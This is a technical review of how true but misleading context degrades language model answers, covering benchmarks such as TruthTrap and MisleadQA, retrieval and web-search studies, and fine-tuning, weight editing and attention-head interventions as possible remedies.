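# Fine-tuning and weight editing as remedies for language models misled by distracting information

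## What is accurate but misleading context, and how can a model's weights be changed?

Large language models are programs that generate text one word or word-piece at a time, and people now use them to answer factual questions. A question usually comes with other text, such as a document added by a search tool, a remark from the user, or earlier conversation. This surrounding text is the *context*, and it can lead a model to a wrong answer even when all of it is true.

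*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari et al., 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions about Iran in English and Farsi, illustrates how accurate context can mislead a model. In one question, models choose whether the first wife of the Iranian writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from Switzerland, Germany, Austria or France. The answer is Switzerland, because in 1914 he married Josephine, a Swiss student. The researchers added one accurate sentence to the prompt, saying that he married a German student named Margaret Egert in 1931, and most of the models then answered Germany.

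The added sentence describes Napoleon's second marriage but omits his first. To answer correctly, a model must either detect the omission or have learned about Josephine in training. One suggested remedy is to change the model itself, by training it further or by altering a few of its internal numbers, so that such sentences no longer mislead it.

### Four kinds of unhelpful context

A *distractor* is context that does not help answer the question and may lead the model to a wrong answer. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built around matched pairs of false and true distractors. One of its questions, which illustrates the whole range of distractors, is what the minimum wage in Nebraska was on January 1, 1997. The correct answer is $4.25 an hour.

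| Kind of context | Example | True? | Points to a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Adams Township lies in Clinton County, Ohio. | Yes | No |
| On-topic text without the answer | Nebraska sets a minimum wage by state law. | Yes | No |
| False statement | Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997 was 5.15 dollars. | No | Yes |
| True but misleading context | Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1998 was 5.15 dollars. | Yes | Yes |

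Most training experiments use coarser categories. They usually concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and adds the results to the prompt. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a typical three-way split: related text without the correct answer, unrelated text, and related text with incorrect information. True but misleading context falls into the first category, along with related passages that are merely useless.

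Differences in how researchers produce distractors add to the confusion. *RbFT* (2025), a training method, uses random documents from the entire collection and on-topic ones from the lower ranks of the search results, for instance below fiftieth place. For its false documents, a language model invented a wrong answer and rewrote the documents to fit it. Sampling from the lower ranks will pick up some documents that name a tempting rival answer and others that name none. *NOVA* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which requests on-topic passages containing nothing that could lead to the right answer or to any alternative. Such passages cannot be accurate but misleading context in the sense used here.

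*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) includes a "related topic" passage that is true but misleading. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, the passage gives the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, which a careless reader could mistake for the answer. The paper also measures distraction by degree. A model is told to answer from the passage or abstain, and the distracting effect of an irrelevant passage is the probability that the model does not abstain. This measure applies to both true and false passages, so a high score does not show which kind the model was given. A training result on "related" distractors therefore may or may not carry over to true but misleading context, depending on what the passages contained.

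### Why fact-checking misses true but misleading context

Wang and colleagues define exactly when context is true and when it applies to a question. Suppose a piece of context gives a value $v_c$ for a scope $s_c$, meaning a particular entity, time and place. Let $s$ be the scope of the question, and let $v$ map any scope to its correct value. The context is true if $v_c = v(s_c)$ and applies to the question if $s_c = s$. Context that supports the right answer must meet both conditions. The false Nebraska sentence has the right date but the wrong wage, so it fails the first. The sentence about 1998 is true but has the wrong scope.

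A fact-checker in the narrow sense checks only whether a statement is true. It can do this without seeing the question, but the 1998 figure is a wrong answer only in relation to the question. Shafiei and colleagues ran this kind of check by showing models each misleading hint by itself and asking whether it was true, false or uncertain. The correct reply was always "true", so a perfect fact-checker would have approved every misleading hint in the benchmark.

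*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, counts detecting technically true but misleading claims as part of a professional fact-checker's job, and acknowledges that such claims are a real limit on formal methods. Automated detection has mostly focused on whether a claim is sound, which depends on its meaning, rather than whether it misleads, which depends on what a reader infers from it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a paper on news previews, similarly criticizes misinformation research for mainly targeting incorrect content, although omissions can also deceive. The Jamalzadeh sentence also misleads by omission.

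A model's own judgment of whether context is relevant is also unreliable. In the tests for *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of ways to handle context, models often labeled a passage irrelevant because it contradicted their memory, even when instructed to ignore that memory. Confusing relevance with truth in this way may screen out a false sentence, but it gives no reason to reject a true sentence about the wrong year, which doesn't contradict the model's memory.

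### Context and stored knowledge

A model can also answer without context, using its *stored knowledge*. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it resides in the model's parameters, or *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. Context affects only the answers to prompts that contain it, whereas weights affect every answer and stay fixed until somebody trains or edits the model.

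Developers supply context because a model's stored knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, but the two sources can conflict. Wang and colleagues first put each question to a model without context and kept only those it answered correctly, so ignorance was unlikely to explain errors that appeared once context was added. On those questions, a true sentence about the wrong time, place or entity led their six models to the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time on average. These were fairly small open models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, and they answered without reasoning first, so the figure may not hold for the strongest current systems.

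### How training and editing change the weights

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. Its simplest form is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ made up of tokens (words or word-pieces) $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

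$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) specifies for the standard recipe, so the model does not learn to imitate the prompt.

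Suppose the prompt contains the Nebraska question and the misleading sentence about 1998, and the given answer is 4.25. For simplicity, we treat the answer as one token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, and if the probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and goes on to the next examples.

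Any change that makes 4.25 more probable will lower the loss. The model might learn to compare the two dates, as intended, but it might also memorize one wage or learn to ignore context altogether. The loss on this example is the same in all three cases, so the trainer has to rule out the last two with other examples, such as prompts whose context does contain the answer.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and needs a great deal of memory. *Low-rank adapters*, usually called LoRA (for low-rank adaptation), are a cheaper alternative. Weights sit in large matrices, and LoRA leaves a chosen matrix $W$ frozen while training a correction to it:

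$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 trainable numbers, or about 0.4% as many as $W$. An engineer can later remove the correction and recover the old model. LoRA restricts how the weights may change but does not set the training objective, so it can be combined with SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning.

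*Preference training* uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. For the Jamalzadeh prompt, the pair could be Switzerland, marked as better, and Germany, whereas SFT would show the model only Switzerland. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), distinguishes preference methods from SFT by this negative feedback and by their use of whole responses rather than one token at a time. In the original method, people rank answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much easier to run. It trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model, using what *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as a supervised-style loss.

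In *reinforcement learning* (RL) the model produces its own answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The usual objective, which *Alignment Tampering* (2026) sets out for training on human feedback, is to maximize the expected reward while limiting drift from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

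The first term is the average reward $r$ over the answers that the model produces. The second measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. DPO pursues the same objective with a different method. A program can assign the reward instead of a person when it can check the answer, as with a multiple-choice question. Lambert calls this RL with verifiable rewards. Somebody still has to decide how much to reward an abstention. If "insufficient information" gets as little reward as a wrong answer, the model loses nothing by guessing. If it gets nearly as much as a right answer, the model may abstain on questions it could have answered.

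*Weight editing* makes a small change to selected weights, usually to replace one stored fact, such as the name of a country's prime minister, without retraining the model. Some researchers also use the term for changes in behaviour. For example, the method in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) targets a small share of the weights, between 0.25% and 2% in one set of experiments, to change how a model responds to instructions such as a request to lie.

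### The goal is a conditional skill

The aim is a model that uses context that answers the question and ignores the rest. The earlier sentence about Nebraska's wage in 1998 is a distractor when the question is about 1997, but it gives the answer when the question is about 1998. Editing the 1997 figure into the weights might fix the first question, but it would not help with other states or years. A model that always ignored such sentences would need to have memorized every wage. The model needs to learn to compare the context with the question, which is a skill rather than a fact.

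*Robustness to distractors* is how little a model's accuracy falls when distractors are added. *Context-faithfulness* is how reliably a model follows the context it is given, including context that contradicts its stored knowledge. Improving one can reduce the other. Wang and colleagues saw this without any training when they instructed models to answer only from applicable context and otherwise to abstain. The models chose the misleading answer less often, mainly because they abstained far more. But when the prompt contained only the correct context, their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. Wang and colleagues therefore want evaluations to report correct answers, misled answers and abstentions together, which seems right for training experiments too.

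Models do not seem to learn to resist misleading context simply by becoming more capable in general. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger models were better at picking up a task from examples in the prompt but less resistant to misleading rules. Those rules were conveyed mainly through examples, so they differ from accurate but misleading context, such as a true sentence about a second wife. Still, the result suggests that following context and knowing when not to follow it are separate abilities.

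A model that rightly disregards the sentence about Margaret Egert, and has never learned about Josephine, has no basis for an answer and should respond that the information is insufficient. *MisleadQA* includes that option, but *TruthTrap* requires a choice among four countries.

### The untested proposal

In the limitations section of their paper, Shafiei and colleagues write that methods which change a model's weights, such as fine-tuning or weight editing, "may further benefit our tasks". They also think chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, could plausibly help. They leave all of this to future work, citing scope and resources. They do not specify what the training examples would contain or which weights an editor would change.

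The suggestion to fine-tune or edit the models could mean two different repairs. The first would fill gaps in their stored knowledge. Even without a hint, the models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on average, so fine-tuning on Iranian history or editing in the marriage of 1914 could raise the scores. A model repaired in that way might still fail on the question about Nebraska's wages. The second, more ambitious repair would teach the model to compare the context with the question. If it worked, the model should improve on subjects that the training didn't cover, without losing accuracy where the context is right.

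## How much accuracy do models lose to true but off-target information?

Fine-tuning and weight editing are worth trying only if distracting information causes large losses, and on *TruthTrap* it does. Adding one true but misleading sentence to the prompt cut the average accuracy of nine models from 48% to 23% in English, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When the prompt also states the right answer, the average loss shrinks to about 15 points, and two of the nine models lose no accuracy.

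### Hints chosen to mislead

Shafiei and colleagues built the benchmark from Farsi Wikipedia because its entries on Iranian subjects tend to be fuller. GPT-4o found 150 suitable pages, 15 for each of ten categories such as food, religion and sport. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then drafted 15 questions per page, each with four options, an explanation that gives the right answer, and a hint that is true but does not answer the question.

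Two native Farsi speakers with backgrounds in Iranian studies cut the 2,250 drafts to 1,000. One compared every explanation and answer with the Wikipedia page and corrected or dropped those that did not match. The other independently reviewed the finished set, and the two disagreed only about how to classify 23 questions. Claude translated the set into English, and both annotators checked the translation.

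The annotators also made the hints more specific. For a question about which province has the largest share of Iran's saffron fields, Claude had drafted a vague argument that South Khorasan is large and populous and so must grow a lot of saffron. The annotator replaced it with a statement that saffron's birthplace is Qaen, a county in South Khorasan. Annotators removed any question for which they could not find a suitable hint.

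*TruthTrap* therefore measures how models respond to true sentences chosen to mislead them, not how often ordinary search results would mislead them. The hints are "true" only in the sense that they agree with Wikipedia.

### Half of the right answers disappeared

Each model answered the questions first without context, then with the explanation added, and then with the hint added. In two further conditions, it judged whether the explanation and the hint were true. The prompt introduced the extra sentence with "Here is a piece of information". The model had to reply with only an option number, so it could not reason in writing or abstain.

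| Average in English | No context | With explanation | With misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 48.27% | 96.77% | 22.77% |
| Hinted option | 22.70% | 1.95% | 67.13% |
| Anything else (calculated) | 29.03% | 1.28% | 10.10% |

The hinted option gained 44.4 points, while correct answers fell by 25.5 points and the remaining answers by 18.9. In net terms, more than two fifths of the gain came from questions that the models already got wrong. The 44.4-point rise therefore overstates the damage, because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't reduce accuracy. The 25.5-point fall is still serious, since it is more than half of the correct answers that the models gave without context.

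In 956 questions, the hint favours a particular wrong option. In the other 44, it makes the correct option sound unappealing, so any wrong answer is scored as a success for the hint.

These figures help show how much a repair could achieve, because training a model to resist distracting information can help only with questions it can answer unaided or could answer from the rest of its context. If a model has never learned about Jamalzadeh's first wife, training it to resist the hint would only replace a misled guess with an uninformed one.

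### What changes when the right answer is also in the prompt

In an appendix, Shafiei and colleagues report results for models given both the explanation and the hint. This better isolates whether a model can tell which sentence answers the question, because the model's stored knowledge hardly matters. The English results for all nine models, in percent correct, are as follows.

| Model | No context | Hint | Explanation | Explanation and hint |
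|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3 | 24.5 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 44.0 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 26.4 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 98.5 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 46.7 | 21.9 | 97.8 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.9 | 19.1 | 97.7 | 90.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 44.6 | 18.8 | 97.5 | 77.2 |
| Command R7B | 36.5 | 15.6 | 93.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 15.5 | 92.9 | 57.3 |

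Claude lost 34 points of accuracy when the prompt included a hint alone, but almost none when the explanation appeared beside the hint. It could evidently pick out the sentence that answered the question, but without that sentence, the hint led it to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B had a more basic problem, losing 36 points even when the prompt contained the right answer. A training set that helps one model may therefore do little for the other.

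Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the proprietary models lost less accuracy to hints than the open ones, but their English results barely support this. The three proprietary models (Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini) lost an average of 24.9 points, and the six open models lost an average of 25.8. GPT-4o accounts for the difference because it lost only 13 points. Claude and Gemini lost an average of nearly 31.

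### Errors in the published figures

The gap between proprietary and open models looks wider in Farsi, but part of the evidence is a faulty row of data. GPT-4o's Farsi scores without context (43.99% correct, 41.58% on the hinted option) are identical to its English scores with a hint, both overall and in each of the ten categories. Somebody probably entered results from the wrong run. The error is more likely in the Farsi baseline, because no other model chose the hinted option more than 30% of the time before seeing a hint.

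As printed, GPT-4o's loss in Farsi is just 3 points, which would make the model look almost unaffected. The other eight models lost an average of 27.2 points in Farsi and 27.0 in English, so on average the language of the question made almost no difference for them.

Some printed averages also differ slightly from the means of the table's nine rows. In English, the rows average 48.05% correct without context and 22.55% with a hint, while the printed averages are 48.27% and 22.77%. Accuracy falls by 25.5 points either way. The figure for the hinted option averages 66.0% across the rows but is printed as 67.1%.

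The appendix on the combined condition has a worse problem in its columns for hinted answers. For Gemma in English, it lists 90.2% correct answers overall but 29.5% hinted wrong answers on 956 of the 1,000 questions, which can't both be true. Two columns are probably swapped for some models. The accuracy column is not affected.

### Doubtful labels did not protect the models

All the hints were true, but when the models judged them in isolation, they labelled only about 41% of the English ones true. That figure is the average of the table's nine rows, although the printed average is 45%. Mistral labelled only 11% of the English hints true and still chose the hinted option 69% of the time, so it often followed hints it had rejected.

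Models changed their answers more often after statements they had labelled false or uncertain (about 50%) than after those they had labelled true (about 35%). These figures cover both hints and explanations.

A more mundane explanation is that a model that recognises a statement as true probably knows the subject, so it is more likely to have a correct answer already and less likely to change it. The method of counting matters too. If a model had chosen the hinted option before it saw the hint, the hint could not change its answer, however much weight the model gave it. Shafiei and colleagues include a second count that adds these cases, and in it the gap between true and false statements nearly disappears. Its nine English rows for hints average 58% for statements labelled true, 59% for those labelled false and 68% for those labelled uncertain.

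A model's judgment of whether a hint is true does little to predict whether the hint will mislead it. Teaching models to recognise true statements would therefore not stop hints from misleading them, and might make them more likely to use the hints.

It is uncertain how far the results extend beyond Iranian subjects. Irrelevant sentences also lower scores on school arithmetic in the benchmark GSM-IC and on medical questions in MedDistractQA, so the weakness is not limited to questions about Iran, though the size of the loss may be specific to them. The multiple-choice format also lists the tempting wrong answer among the options, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

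### True records from the wrong year

Financial statements can easily provide true but misleading context, since last year's statement is accurate and looks almost the same as this year's. The AI company Seekr tested two models on 80 questions about US Treasury statements, according to Sugue's trade press article *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (2026). With only the correct statement in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 92.5%. When Seekr added similar statements from other years, Llama's score fell to 85.0% and Qwen's to 87.5%.

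These drops are eight and four questions, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. But they are in the same direction as the result of the combined condition in *TruthTrap*, and they occurred without anyone writing a hint.

Seekr also ran the whole process, with software searching all the statements. On the questions they answered, Llama's accuracy was then 37.1% and Qwen's was 30.4%. Most of that further loss came from searches that returned the wrong record. Retraining the answering model would not improve the search, although it might teach the model to abstain when the year does not match.

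Seekr, a vendor, stands to gain from these results. When it announced SeekrGuard, a product for evaluating AI models, Seekr (2025) argued that companies put themselves at risk by deploying models without rigorous testing. Its study used public documents, so the answers are easy to check, but both models date from 2024.

### Newer models with web search

More recent models make related mistakes when they search the web themselves. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions in their original wording. The most common cause of error was a failed search (38.8%). The second most common was on-topic sources with "smart but wrong" details that did not correctly answer the question. This category resembles true but misleading context, though it may also include inaccurate pages.

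In a harsher test, reported in The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu gave eleven models a working search tool but deleted every document that supported an answer. The questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark that normally takes many searches per question. Every model did worse than it had with no search tool. MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell from 44.5% without the tool to 8.0% with it, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

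Relative to the models' starting accuracy, these drops are larger than any in *TruthTrap*, and the models are from the first half of 2026. The cause is less clear, however, because the pages left in the index could have been misleading, false or merely useless. A model may also drop a correct guess because it finds no support for it, even if no page suggests another answer. The test shows that newer models can still lose correct answers when search results do not help, but it does not isolate the effect of true statements.

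### A small share of distractors does much of the damage

*TruthTrap* adds a single sentence, but a search system may add hundreds of passages. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured how accuracy changes as distractors make up a larger share of a long prompt. Every prompt contained one passage with the answer. The rest was a mix of filler and "hard" distractors, which were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had matched to the question. GPT-4o-mini screened out any that contained the answer. The distractors did not have to name a rival answer, so some would have been misleading and others just unhelpful.

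The filler was either random Wikipedia passages or a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, repeated over and over. Keeping the total length fixed, Gao and colleagues raised the share of hard distractors from zero to 100% and calculated how much of the total loss came in the first tenth:

$$R = \frac{A_0 - A_{10}}{A_0 - A_{100}}$$

Here $A_n$ is the accuracy when hard distractors make up $n$ percent of the mixture. If every distractor reduced accuracy equally, the ratio $R$ would be 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, with 128,000 tokens of context and the repeated filler, $R$ was 0.58, so the first tenth of the distractors caused more than half of the loss. The pattern held across most combinations of model, dataset and length, although in some $R$ was near or below 0.1.

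Their explanation concerns *attention*, the calculation by which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text when it produces the next token. The weights in this calculation must add up to one, so passages compete for them. If $p$ is the share of hard distractors, the attention on the passage with the answer is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the pull of the distractor text if all of it were filler, $b$ is its pull if all of it were hard distractors, and $c$ is the pull of everything else, such as the question. Hard distractors resemble the question, so $b$ is much larger than $a$. In a long prompt the $1$ and $c$ hardly matter, and the attention that remains, as a fraction of what the passage had with no hard distractors, is roughly

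$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)} \approx \frac{1}{1 + p\,(b/a - 1)}$$

When $b/a$ is about 55, one of the values that Gao and colleagues plot, replacing a tenth of the filler with hard distractors removes 84% of the attention on the right passage. Replacing the rest removes only another 14% of the original amount. The formula reproduces the shape of the curve, although it treats all hard distractors as equally attractive, which real passages are not, and attention is only a rough guide to accuracy.

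The name "first drop" is slightly misleading, though, because a tenth of a 128,000-token prompt is about a hundred passages of the length used here. The result doesn't show what one misleading passage would do at that scale. Gao and colleagues also found that removing distractors after the search helped mainly by shortening the prompt, and that removing their content helped only when almost no distractors remained. Search systems will rarely be that precise, which strengthens the case for making the model itself more resistant, if training can do that.

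### Larger models can be easier to distract

Larger models do not always handle distracting information better. In the combined condition of *TruthTrap*, the two smallest models did worst, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3. With another kind of distractor, models can do worse as they grow.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DistractionIF, a benchmark of text-processing tasks such as translating a document or extracting names from it. Each document contains three stray fragments that look like instructions, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or a leftover "Output as JSON". The model should treat them as part of the text. It passes only if it does the task, keeps the right format and follows none of the three fragments. These fragments differ from true but misleading context because they are neither true nor false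 and do not point to a wrong fact. In both cases, though, the model has to determine what role a piece of context should play.

When Qwen3 models answered without written reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Reasoning before answering lowered the pass rate in the ordinary models up to 32 billion weights, but raised it in three "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The largest models all have that design, so Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from that of size. Proprietary models generally scored higher than the open ones, so the decline with size may be specific to how Qwen3 was trained.

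To look for a cause, Su and colleagues compared each model's perplexity on good and distracted answers. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The distracted answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the good ones in the smallest model, but only 1.30 times in the 32-billion-parameter model. They conclude that larger models distinguish less between obeying a stray instruction and ignoring it. But the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the other large Qwen3 models may assign its wording a higher probability for reasons unrelated to distraction.

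They then tried a remedy that changes the weights. They generated 2,000 new training tasks and trained Qwen3-8B on them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same prompt. The reward was the share of the five pass criteria that an answer met.

| Qwen3-8B, score in percent | Before training | After training |
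|---|---|---|
| Task and document in one message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Document first, task in the next message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Task in the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFBench (general instruction following) | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| IFEval (general instruction following) | 82.1 | 83.0 |

The training tasks all used the one-message format, but the model also improved in the other two formats, which suggests that it learned more than a layout. It also followed ordinary instructions as well as before. However, it failed between a quarter and a third of the tasks. The same process produced the training and test tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of stray instructions.

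The result shows that training can reduce one sort of distraction with little apparent downside, but *TruthTrap* would require models to learn something harder. A model can do well on DistractionIF by never obeying anything inside the document, whereas no such fixed rule exists for sentences like the one about Nebraska's wage in 1998.

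## Why do models follow information that does not answer the question?

A model that picks Germany as the home of Jamalzadeh's first wife may never have learned the answer and so use the added sentence as a clue. It may have learned the answer but fail to retrieve it when the prompt contains other text. Or training may have taught it to use whatever the prompt contains. These causes produce the same wrong answer but need different remedies. For example, teaching a model more facts will not help if it had already learned them.

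### A reasonable guess from a wrong assumption

Suppose a model knows nothing about Jamalzadeh and gives each of the four countries a probability of 25%. It also believes that text added to a question is four times likelier to mention the right option than any given wrong one. The added text mentions Germany. Let $m$ be the probability of such a mention when some other country is correct, so that $4m$ is the probability when Germany is correct. Bayes' rule then gives

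$$P(\text{Germany} \mid \text{mentioned}) = \frac{\tfrac14 \cdot 4m}{\tfrac14 \cdot 4m + 3 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot m} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

The other three countries fall to 14% each, so Germany is the best guess. This guess depends on an assumption about why the hint is in the prompt. The assumption is reasonable for most search results and most text that people paste into a prompt, but it fails in *TruthTrap* because the annotators chose hints that favour wrong options.

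The same reasoning can overturn a right answer that the model only weakly favors. If the model starts with 40% on Switzerland and 20% on each of the three other answers, the mention of Germany multiplies Germany's weight by four, and Germany ends at 50% against Switzerland's 25%. Switzerland would stay ahead only if the model initially gave it more than four times Germany's probability.

If this account is right, models should be easier to mislead where their knowledge is weak. *CUB* reports a correlation of about 0.36 between the strength of a model's memory and its accuracy with irrelevant context on two datasets, a modest link in the expected direction. Since the models in *TruthTrap* answered fewer than half of the questions correctly without help, they must have given many of the hinted answers because they didn't know the correct ones.

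Wang and colleagues found that true distractors misled their models in 29.3% of cases on questions that the models had already answered correctly. This seems to count against ignorance as the explanation, although one correct answer is weak evidence that a model knew it. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed among the four real options on the rest would get 55% right, including 15 points from luck. The models could also choose "insufficient information", which should have reduced guessing but would not remove answers that a model held only weakly.

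Adding the correct sentence to the prompt reduced the rate at which the true distractor misled models to just 0.9%. Given both sentences, models could evidently match the date or place to the question, which suggests that they had used the distractor largely because they had nothing better. However, the sentences in *MisleadQA* state their date or place outright. The less explicit hints in *TruthTrap* still lowered models' scores by about 15 points when the answer was in the prompt.

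### When unrelated text weakens the right answer

Models can abandon an answer they know even when the added text mentions no competing answer, so ignorance cannot explain the harm. For example, "Computers are useful" gives no reason to prefer any city as the capital of Germany. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which six models abandoned a known answer in over 60% of cases after receiving added context, whether or not it was relevant.

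Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The distractors were unrelated to the question, like the sentence about Adams Township in the Nebraska example, so the findings apply to true but misleading context only if the same components are involved.

Each layer of a model has many *attention heads*, which pass information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. The outputs of the heads and other components add up to a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and the model converts these logits into probabilities. Kukreja and colleagues measured how the right answer's logit changed when they put unrelated text before the question, either a short statement or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens.

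| Model | Statement: change in logit | Statement: change in lead over best rival | Paragraph: change in logit | Paragraph: change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

The right answer's lead over its rivals matters more than its logit, because the lead determines which answer the model gives. In Llama and Mistral, the short statement lowered the rivals' logits almost as much as the right answer's, so the fall in the right answer's logit alone exaggerates the damage. In Qwen, the short statement even helped.

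Kukreja and colleagues then traced where the support went. The model's information about Germany survived: at the word "Germany", the layers that add associations to each word did so about as strongly as before. Heads in the middle layers that normally find the answer in a passage also behaved well, giving about 1% of their attention to unrelated text and 19% to 27% to a real answer. The problem lay elsewhere, and to find it they gave every head $h$ a score:

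$$s(h) = \text{average of } \; a_h \cdot \max\left(0,\; d_h^{\text{clean}} - d_h^{\text{distracted}}\right)$$

Here $a_h$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the unrelated text, and $d_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured without and with that text. For example, a head scores 0.06 if 30% of its attention goes to the sentence about computers and its contribution to Berlin's logit falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when that sentence is added. The 20 highest-scoring heads in each model are its *intrusion heads*. In Llama, 17 of the 20 are in the last third of the layers.

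Kukreja and colleagues studied a set of heads similar to these and separated what the heads took from the unrelated text from what they took from everything else. The right answer lost support because the heads passed on less from the question itself. The part from the unrelated text promoted words such as "computers" but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' contribution to the right answer fell by 2.95, of which the unrelated text directly accounted for 0.04.

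The researchers tested whether the twenty intrusion heads matter by replacing their outputs with those from a run without the distractor. For the short statement, this restored between 18% and 93% of the lost logit in the four models that had lost any. For the paragraph, it restored about 23% to 74%. Replacing the outputs of twenty random heads restored less than 5%. The intrusion heads therefore cause part of the loss, but in Llama and Mistral other components cause most of it.

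### What happens when the heads cannot see the context

Kukreja and colleagues tested two main interventions on four tasks, using every model except GPT-2 XL. The first replaces the model's entire internal state at the last position, in a late layer, with the state from a prompt without the distractors. This shows how much of the damage is reversible, but it has no practical use because anyone who could prepare the clean prompt could simply use it to ask the question. The second uses a mask to stop about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of all heads, from attending to the context, which shifts their attention to the rest of the prompt. If a head had been giving a quarter of its attention to the context, the mask multiplies the contribution of everything else by 1.33.

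| Task and added distractors | Lost accuracy restored by replacing the state | By masking about ten heads | By masking twenty heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC: unneeded quantities in arithmetic problems | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC: one irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA: Wikipedia paragraphs without needed evidence | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
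| PubMedQA: irrelevant medical abstracts | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |

Masking twenty heads probably helped less than masking ten because the larger set includes some heads that also retrieve useful evidence, while the ten-head set includes none. The researchers chose the ten heads once, on simple factual questions, and did not adjust them for these tasks, yet the mask still worked. This is the best evidence that different distractors mislead the model through some of the same components.

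The averages combine uneven results. Adding eight paragraphs to the HotpotQA questions lowered Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. Adding four lowered accuracy to 44%, and the mask made no difference. When the same conditions are averaged for every intervention, as in an appendix, the mask's recovery on PubMedQA is 45%, not 63%.

It is also unclear whether the mask works by restoring recall. On short factual prompts, it raised the right answer's logit in Llama by only about 0.01, compared with a drop of more than 1. On the longer tasks, it may help mainly by weakening the influence of the distractors' words.

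The mask blocks useful context along with useless context. When a prompt contained both an unrelated passage and the answer, blocking a set of intrusion heads from all of the context made the right answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The same mask may not suit the instruction-trained models people use. In the instruction-trained version of Llama, the ranking of heads was similar, but the ten selected heads overlapped only partly with those in the base version, and masking them slightly lowered the right answer's logit after a long distractor. The mask operates while the model runs and changes no weights, so these results suggest a possible target for editing but do not show that an edit would work.

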